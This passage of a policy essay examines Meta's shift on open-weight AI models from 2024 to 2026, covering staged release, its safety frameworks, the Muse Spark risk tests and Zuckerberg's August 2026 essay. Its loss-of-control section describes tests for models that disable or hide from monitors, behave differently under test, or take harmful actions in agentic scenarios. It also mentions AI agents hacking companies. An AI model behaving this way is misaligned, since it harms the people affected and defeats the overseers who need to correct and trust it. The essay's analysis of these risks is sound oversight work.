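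The earlier example can show when this is worthwhile. Suppose that hosting the model for a few months before release costs 1 point if it is safe, because the benefits arrive later. Suppose also that the trial exposes 80% of dangerous models, which then stay hosted. At a 5% chance of danger, the staged approach is worth

0.95 × 9 − 0.05 × (0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 200) = 5.75

That is better than both immediate release, at −0.5, and permanent hosting, at 4.7. But if the trial exposed only half of the dangerous models, it would be worth about 3, and the developer would do better to keep the weights private. The trial has to expose at least 68% of dangerous models to be better than permanent hosting, and nobody knows whether real trials come close to that. Users may behave well because they are being monitored, and the developer's filters may hide what the model would do without them. The example also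 assumes that the trial never raises a false alarm about a safe model.

Staged release makes less sense for a model that barely improves on what people can already download. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* proposes setting release conditions according to the danger, with stricter requirements for more advanced systems. Tse and colleagues similarly suggest full release for models whose risks are broadly acceptable even after tampering, restricted or staged release for those with intermediate risks, and no release for those that cross a red line.

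Z.ai tried a short version with GLM-5.3. Selected security partners tested the model in controlled settings, and on 14 August 2026 Z.ai made it available through its own services while holding back the weights for more testing and hardening. It published the weights two weeks later, on 28 August, which left defenders very little time. When it announced the model, Z.ai said its systems had found 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects and that it had publicly disclosed 53 of the flaws. It was still notifying developers about many of the others. Unless those developers worked unusually fast, many of the flaws were probably still unfixed when the model became available for anyone to download.

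Thinking Machines says that a staged release shouldn't automatically end with publishing the weights, and that each step should depend on what the developer has learned. Z.ai had already said on 14 August that it would publish in roughly two weeks. A trial with an announced release date can still turn up faults to fix, but the developer will find it harder to conclude that it shouldn't publish at all.

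## Has Meta acted on the argument since 2024?

Meta has faced the same choice as Z.ai several times since the letter. It has opened some of its later models, kept others closed, and written rules for deciding when a model is too dangerous to release. The rules grew out of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which Meta signed in May 2024, before the letter. Companies that signed agreed to say publicly what risks they would consider intolerable.

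### The first limits

Meta published its Frontier AI Framework on 3 February 2025 for models that matched or exceeded the most advanced ones of the time. It wanted to keep the risk of catastrophe "within tolerable levels". The framework covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, which are mostly intentional harm. Zuckerberg's letter had put most catastrophic scenarios under unintentional harm, but six months later Meta had limits for catastrophic misuse and none for a model that escaped its operators' control.

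The framework sorted models into three levels of risk. Meta would release a model if its risk was moderate. If the risk was high, Meta would keep the model inside the company until safeguards reduced the risk to moderate. If the risk was critical, Meta would stop development and limit access to a few experts, according to the Tom's Guide article *Meta acknowledges 'critical risk' AI systems that are too dangerous to develop*.

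Zuckerberg had argued in the letter that open AI models would be safer than closed ones. Under the framework, Meta instead judges whether a particular model is safe enough to release, and can decide that it isn't. Meta could still have believed that openness was safer in general, but it no longer relied on that belief to decide what to release. The limits didn't stop it from publishing the weights of Llama 4 two months later.

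After Llama 4 disappointed, Zuckerberg hired Alexandr Wang, who had run the data company Scale AI, in June 2025 to lead the new Meta Superintelligence Labs. On 30 July he published a short letter about "personal superintelligence", highly capable AI that helps individuals pursue their own goals. He wanted to share its benefits as widely as possible, but Fortune (2025) reported that he also expected "novel safety concerns", so he said Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced.

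Zuckerberg didn't specify the concerns, so we can't tell whether he meant misuse or loss of control. In 2024 he presented openness as a protection against both kinds of harm, but a year later he named it among the things that needed care. The two positions are compatible if openness is safer up to some level of ability and more dangerous beyond it, but the 2024 letter contains no such limit.

### Muse Spark stays closed

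On 8 April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark, the first model from Wang's group. People could use it on Meta's website and in its app, and a few selected customers had API access. It was Meta's first AI model without open weights, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model*. The same day, Zuckerberg promised that the Muse family would include new open-source models, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026).

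Before the launch, Meta tested how far Muse Spark could help someone with chemical or biological weapons. It rated the model without safeguards "high risk" because it could not rule out that this version would contribute materially to one of the attacks it had defined. Meta's tests are meant to show that a danger is absent, and failing to show this is a weaker result than finding that the model would enable an attack.

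Some of the tests covered what Meta calls bottlenecks, the difficult steps that tend to stop people from making or using such weapons. Meta compared Muse Spark with three open models that it didn't name. Higher scores mean greater ability:

| Bottleneck test | Muse Spark | Open model A | Open model B | Open model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical threats | 66.7 | 53.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Biological threats | 50.0 | 56.3 | 25.0 | 29.0 |
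| Carrying out an attack | 92.0 | 92.0 | 62.0 | 33.0 |

Meta had filtered the training data and trained the model to refuse. It then added guardrails around the system, along with ways to detect people who persistently tried to misuse the model and to follow suspicious users' behaviour over a long period. With these safeguards in place, the system refused 98% of requests in a test on biological weapons and 99.4% in one on chemical agents. Meta lowered the risk rating to "moderate or lower" and launched the model.

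The lower rating applies to Muse Spark as part of Meta's own assistant. If Meta had published the weights, the model would have kept the effects of the data filtering and its refusals, but anyone could have tried to remove the refusals with a little further training. The guardrails and monitoring would have stayed on Meta's machines. Meta would have had to show that the risk was still moderate without most of the safeguards that had reduced it.

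Wang made the same connection at a conference in San Francisco on 4 June. Observer's *Alexandr Wang Defends Meta's Muse Spark as an 'Appetizer'* (2026) reported that the model had set off internal alerts during development, including some about biological risks. Wang said that Meta has many ways to reduce such risks when it launches a model in a product, but that "it's much harder to do that when you open-source the model." He was describing a general difficulty, and the quotation doesn't show that the biological finding alone kept the weights private. But his statement is close to the opposite of the letter's claim that Llama with its safety systems would probably be safer than closed models.

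On the bottleneck tests, open model A did as well as Muse Spark at carrying out an attack and slightly better on biological threats. If those tests are a good guide, anyone who wanted this kind of help could already download most of it, and withholding Muse Spark achieved little. Meta could have used that comparison to justify an open release, but it kept the weights private.

### The 2026 framework

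Meta judged Muse Spark under a new version of its rules, Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, dated 7 April 2026 and published on the day of the launch. The three levels survived, but Meta changed what happens at each:

| Risk before safeguards | 2025 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate or lower | Release | Deploy |
| High | Don't release until safeguards reduce the risk to moderate | Deploy only with safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate or lower |
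| Critical | Stop development | Continue only with safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate or lower |

For high-risk models, mostly the wording has changed, since Meta could already release them once it had reduced the risk. The rule for critical models is looser, because "stop" has become "continue with safeguards". However, more models should now reach the upper levels. In 2025 Meta mainly asked whether a model would "uniquely enable" an attack, meaning the attack depended on it. A model could hardly meet that standard if a rival had published a similar one. Meta now asks whether the model would "substantially contribute", which only requires it to be a material factor.

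Meta uses two different baselines to judge the risk a model adds. Its framework counts only "net new" catastrophes, meaning those that nobody could cause with existing tools other than general-purpose AI. This baseline is fixed, so it would still capture risk that builds up over several releases. However, Meta defines an uplift study as a comparison with people who have textbooks, the internet and existing AI models, and that baseline rises with every release. Meta does not make clear which baseline takes priority when the two give different results.

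The framework excludes harms that develop slowly or that people can partly repair. Meta says it deals with them through other safety processes. The exclusion covers much of what Zuckerberg listed under unintentional harm in 2024, including bad health advice and AI's influence on its billions of users.

### Loss of control as a separate risk

The largest addition in 2026 is loss of control, which now has its own heading beside cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Meta uses the term for cases where people can no longer steer, change, confine or switch off an AI system that could do a lot in the real world, and have no realistic way to regain control. In the letter, Zuckerberg had grouped such cases with a chatbot's mistakes. Meta's staff now separate the two, as several groups of researchers had already done.

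Meta doesn't try to list every disaster that could follow. It reasons that most paths to disaster pass through the failure of a few controls, and tests whether a model could defeat those controls:

| Control | How it could fail | Early sign that a model might be able to defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before deployment | New abilities appear faster than Meta can test them, or the model behaves differently under test | It completes software tasks that take a professional two hours or more, or changes its test results when a test is designed to prompt this |
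| Monitoring in operation | The model disables the monitors or hides its behaviour from them | It carries out a conflicting side task without doing its main task much worse |

A model that shows one of these signs goes on to more realistic tests. Meta also looks at what the model tends to do. Its examples of acceptable results are a score of at least 40% on MASK, a test of honesty under pressure, and harmful behaviour in at most 50% of cases on a test of misalignment in agents. Muse Spark scored 89.1% on MASK. It took a harmful action in 47.7% of cases on the test with the simulated company, which appears to be the same misalignment test.

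Muse Spark passed by 2.3 percentage points, against a limit that Meta published on the day it launched the model. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored zero on the test, which suggests that a much stricter limit was achievable. But Meta calls these limits illustrative, applies them only to models that have shown certain abilities, and treats them as part of a wider judgement. It rated Muse Spark's risk of loss of control as moderate or lower largely because the model wasn't capable enough. It couldn't sustain long research projects, and it struggled to pursue a hidden aim without its main work suffering. Meta added that a sufficiently sophisticated model could make the whole set of tests look credible, and that behavioural tests alone can't rule this out.

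Meta has not yet set a threshold for self-replication, which Zuckerberg gave as an example of unintentional harm in 2024. It lists self-replication among the "emerging" dangers that need more research, along with models stealing their own weights, which would be unnecessary if the weights were published, and people gradually becoming too dependent on AI to supervise it.

In the framework, Meta expects catastrophic cyberattacks and weapons to come mostly from people misusing a model, whether open or closed, but says that loss of control "may occur with similar probability with any type of deployment", including use inside the company. Zuckerberg had claimed that open models should be significantly safer against unintentional harm. If Meta is now right, openness doesn't greatly change the likelihood of the gravest unintentional harm. The sentence also doesn't support critics who think openness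 makes such harm much more likely.

Meta's definition, though, also includes whether people can regain control, which is harder once a model has been downloaded. Open-weight and closed models could therefore be equally likely to fail, but with quite different consequences.

The framework still mentions public scrutiny. Meta writes that when it opens a model, the wider community can inspect it independently, and expects this to improve the science of testing. But it lists scrutiny as a benefit of openness, not as one of the safeguards that can lower a model's risk level. Meta relies on its own tests and monitors to prevent loss of control.

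### Harder tests for open weights

Meta says in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) that it applies the same standards to open, closed and API models. It does not set the lower ceiling for open models that Tse and colleagues recommend, but it does test the three types differently.

Meta assumes that an attacker can send requests to a model and try jailbreaks and, if the model is open, can also train it further. If Meta is considering publishing a model's weights, it will first train the model in the dangerous subject to estimate how capable an attacker could make it. Mowshowitz had asked for something like this in July 2024, and OpenAI did it with gpt-oss a year later.

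In Meta's test for hacking risk, a model gets ten attempts at each of a set of fairly simple challenges. If its success rate stays below 75% in every category, Meta rates the risk as moderate or lower and can stop testing. A hypothetical model might score 70% in its best category as it stands and 80% after further training. It would pass as a hosted model without a fine-tuning service. If Meta planned to release it openly, the 80% score would count, so Meta would provisionally rate the risk "high" and couldn't publish the model until harder tests had settled the question.

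The same reasoning implies a limit on open release that Meta doesn't spell out. Meta's framework allows the release of a high-risk model only with safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate. For an open model, those safeguards must withstand an attacker who retrains it, and few do. Unless that changes, Meta can follow its framework only by reserving open release for models whose risk is moderate even without safeguards. An exception would be a model that never learned the dangerous material, if filtering training data works for models that large.

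The framework requires an updated safety report for certain changes to a model already in use, such as a move from closed to open release.

### The essay of August 2026

On 10 August 2026, days after the disclosure that a Meta model had hacked another company, Zuckerberg set out his views again in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, the closest thing to a successor to the 2024 letter. He no longer sorts harm by intent. His concerns include job losses, the effects of data centres on nearby towns, misuse, government tyranny, foreign rivals and humanity's control over superintelligence. Misuse corresponds to the letter's category of intentional harm. Of the harms the letter called unintentional, he devotes two sections to control over AI but barely mentions ordinary errors, the only area where the case for scrutiny was strong.

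Zuckerberg does return to scrutiny in the part on cybersecurity, where he repeats that open-source systems have proven more secure and this time adds that people can easily upgrade to the safest version. That is true of much ordinary software. He also says that companies dealing with security incidents, such as Hugging Face, have recently relied on open models to patch their weaknesses. Hugging Face is a good example for his side because its attackers were agents from OpenAI, a mostly closed developer.

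Zuckerberg's main argument is now the balance of power, which he used briefly in 2024 against small bad actors. PPC Land (2026) counted the phrase 23 times in the essay, and he calls the idea "the foundation of safety". He asks readers to imagine that only one person had a superintelligent lawyer and could win cases they didn't deserve to win. He thinks the courts would be fairer than they are today if everyone had such a lawyer. He makes a similar argument about hacking. He doesn't apply it to biology, where it would fail because a second engineered virus wouldn't cancel out the first.

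He has also changed his argument about defenders. In 2024 he argued that openness would keep everyone on similar models, so computing power would decide who had the advantage. Now he says defenders will have more computing power and "in some cases" more advanced models too. He proposes that the leading companies give the government early copies of models that are still in training, so that it can repair critical systems before the public gets access. This is much like the critical period that Pilz and colleagues described. He wants the period to be short because he thinks the country could lose its lead if American releases were delayed by even a month.

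On biological weapons, Zuckerberg would rather restrict physical materials than knowledge, which is a defensible position. He points out that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades but have rarely done so on a significant scale. He writes that "we should adjust our strategy" if harmful examples begin to emerge, but a new strategy would come too late for an open model that had already caused harm.

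### Balancing power against the AI itself

The 2024 letter left open whether a balance of power would work against an AI system that pursued its own aims. In the essay, Zuckerberg says it would, because many people and companies would have agents with different goals, and these agents would check one another as competitors do in an economy. He considers it most dangerous for a few laboratories to train powerful models and keep them to themselves, because nothing could then check those models.

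He also describes the strongest objection to his view. A self-improving AI system might learn to get 100 times as much intelligence, or more, from the same electricity. It could then outweigh everyone else combined while using a fraction of the world's computing power. He answers that people must direct the "significant majority" of intelligence, and that companies such as Meta must build enough computing power to make this possible.

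His own figure shows how demanding that is. Let *s* be the share of the world's computing power that the self-improving system uses, and *m* the number of times more intelligence it gets from each unit than everyone else does. It outweighs everyone else combined when *s* × *m* is greater than 1 − *s*, which means when

*s* > 1 / (1 + *m*)

| Advantage per unit of computing power | Share at which the system outweighs everyone else |
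|---|---|
| None (*m* = 1) | 50% |
| 10 times | 9.1% |
| 100 times | 1.0% |

If people kept 90% of the world's computing power and the system had 10%, a hundredfold advantage per unit of computing power would make it about 11 times as powerful as everyone else together. Reserving most of the computing power for people doesn't preserve the balance unless they also get the improvements. Zuckerberg says elsewhere in the essay that companies copy one another's innovations within months. That helps his case if a few months is too short for the system to do serious damage.

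He is less worried about whether the agents themselves can be trusted. He argues that people won't adopt an agent they distrust, and won't trust one that acts against their interests. He concludes that if billions of people are using and scrutinising their agents, the problem of aligning AI with individuals must have been solved.

This doesn't follow. People avoid agents that they notice acting against them, which gives a developer reason to remove visible faults but not necessarily hidden ones. Meta's framework includes among its dangers a model that behaves well when monitored and differently when it can escape monitoring. Such a model could still have billions of satisfied users. Even a perfectly loyal agent helps a person who means harm, as Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung would point out. Zuckerberg does allow for "important legal and safety boundaries".

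### Open weights or wide access?

Zuckerberg now wants to deliver superintelligence to everyone, mostly through agents rather than downloadable models. Meta plans to run these agents itself and offer them free or cheaply to billions of people. He expresses support for open-source models in a paragraph near the end, where he promises to "resume releasing some open source models soon".

In this version, the balance of power depends much more on how many people can use AI than on who holds the weights. This argument is more flexible, because it can justify a closed product that is widely available. But the company that runs a closed product can change it, charge more for it or withdraw it, so a person whose agent runs on Meta's machines has power only as long as Meta keeps providing the agent. In 2024 Zuckerberg gave this kind of dependence as a reason for opening Llama, citing his experience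 with Apple.

He partly recognises this by promising a fully private mode in which even Meta couldn't see what a user's agent is doing. That would protect users from Meta and governments, but it may be hard to combine with the long-term monitoring that Meta used to lower Muse Spark's risk rating. Filters could still run inside the private system, but Meta would find it harder to notice someone who spread a dangerous project over many innocent-looking conversations.

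### Who approves a release?

Under the April 2026 framework, the chief AI officer or the director of alignment and risk decides whether Meta may deploy a model. The board of directors only oversees compliance in general. In August, Zuckerberg wrote that no one, including himself, should be the sole decision-maker, and that Meta was giving its independent board the power to approve the safety criteria for releasing models and to review whether each release meets them. He encouraged other companies to do something similar.

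This goes beyond the letter, in which Zuckerberg proposed no outside check on Meta's release decisions. He didn't say whether the board could block a release that it thought failed the criteria, or whether it would review the model before launch, and the value of the addition depends on both. The timing is crucial for an open model because Meta can't recall the weights once they are released. Zuckerberg also controls most of the shareholder votes at Meta, so he could replace directors who held up a model he wanted to publish.

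### Two open models and a closed one

Meta released Muse Glimmer, its first open-weight model in the Muse family, on the same day as the essay. Meta designed it for agents that run on a person's own device and can organise files and draft replies. Such agents need access to a lot of private information, which is a good reason to let people run them themselves. Meta also promised to publish the weights of a more powerful model, Muse Spark 1.2, within a few weeks, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026).

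Nine weeks later, on 15 October, Meta released Muse Spark Open. It has 816 billion weights, about twice as many as the largest Llama 3.1, but uses only 42 billion of them at a time. According to Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China's AI dominance* (2026), Meta called it the most powerful open-weight model that an American company had ever released. It is built for complex programming and for agents that work with little human help. At one byte per weight, the model takes up 816 gigabytes, so it can run on two of Apple's most powerful desktop computers, which have a terabyte of memory between them. People who can afford those computers can therefore use it without relying on a cloud company that could cut them off.

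Meta said it had given the model extra safety training because people can modify and run open-weight models themselves. It also said the model had passed release criteria derived from its Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework. Mint gives no test results for either statement.

The results matter because of what Meta found in April. If Muse Spark Open knows as much about biology as the first Muse Spark, its risk before safeguards should also be high. Extra safety training would not be enough to lower that risk, because an attacker can train it away and Meta's April framework requires testers to assume such an attacker. Meta might have filtered out the dangerous knowledge more thoroughly, used better tests that ruled out a danger the earlier ones could not, or changed its criteria. These possibilities would justify very different levels of confidence in the release.

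In the same month Meta launched Muse Wonder and a stronger version, Muse Wonder Full, but did not publish the weights of either. Muse Wonder Full scored 56 and Muse Wonder 52 on an index that the testing company Artificial Analysis compiles from many benchmarks, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta believes Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full models*. Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58, and GPT-6 Astra scored 53. Muse Wonder Full gave Meta the model near the top that Zuckerberg had hoped to have with Llama.

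Asianet Newsable's *Meta Unveils Frontier Muse Wonder Model, Reclaiming Competitive Ground In AI Race* attributed the closed release to money. Meta sells access through an API and through subscriptions that cost up to $200 a month. Zuckerberg told the Financial Times that AI can be "engineered with normal guardrails" and rejected calls for the industry to slow down. If he thinks normal guardrails are enough for Muse Wonder, exceptional danger is a less plausible reason for the closed release.

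### Refined or abandoned?

On a generous reading, Meta has refined its argument. It still thinks openness is good for most models, but it has learned that some abilities are too dangerous to publish and has written down how it will recognise them. Muse Spark fits this reading well, because Meta found a possible danger, explained why its safeguards worked only in its own product, and did not release the weights. Meta returned to open releases when it had a model that it believed met its criteria. If it had lost interest in openness, it would have had little reason to publish a model with 816 billion weights.

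On a harsher reading, Meta has abandoned the argument wherever following it would hurt the company. In 2024, Zuckerberg claimed that open AI would be safer. He made no exception for the strongest models, and he expected future Llama models to become the most advanced in the industry. If openness makes AI safer, it matters most for the most capable models. Meta has kept its own most capable models closed and protects them with monitoring and restricted access, which closed developers had already claimed as advantages.

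Both readings may overstate the role of safety. In the letter, Zuckerberg wrote that selling access to models wasn't Meta's business, so openness cost it little. Selling access is now part of that business. Observer reported that Meta expected to spend between $125 billion and $145 billion on equipment and buildings in 2026, up from $72.2 billion the year before. PPC Land put Meta's advertising revenue for one quarter at $59.36 billion. At that rate, the spending would equal more than half of a year's advertising revenue. Selling subscriptions to a model that nobody can download is one way to recover some of it.

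The licence for Muse Spark Open supports the same conclusion. Llama 3.1's licence required separate terms only from companies with more than 700 million monthly users. Under the new licence, a business with more than $20 million in yearly revenue needs a commercial agreement with Meta before it can sell access to the model through an API, according to Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media*. DeepSeek, a Chinese competitor, lets anyone host its open models without such a limit. Meta's condition protects its income but does not stop an attacker with two desktop computers.

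Meta's commercial motives make its behaviour weak evidence of what it believes about safety. Keeping Muse Spark closed was both the cautious choice and the profitable one, so the decision doesn't show which consideration was stronger. Meta also had commercial motives in 2024, when they favoured openness. In both cases, the motives don't affect whether the arguments Meta gave were sound.

Muse Wonder is a better test of whether Meta has acted on its argument. If Meta's reports show that Muse Wonder was high-risk before safeguards, and that Muse Spark Open stayed moderate-risk even after hostile training, then keeping the first closed and releasing the second both follow from the framework. If Muse Wonder was only moderate-risk before safeguards, Meta could have published it under the framework, and probably kept it closed for commercial reasons. Meta has promised a safety report for every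 frontier model it releases, open or closed, so outsiders should be able to check which is true.
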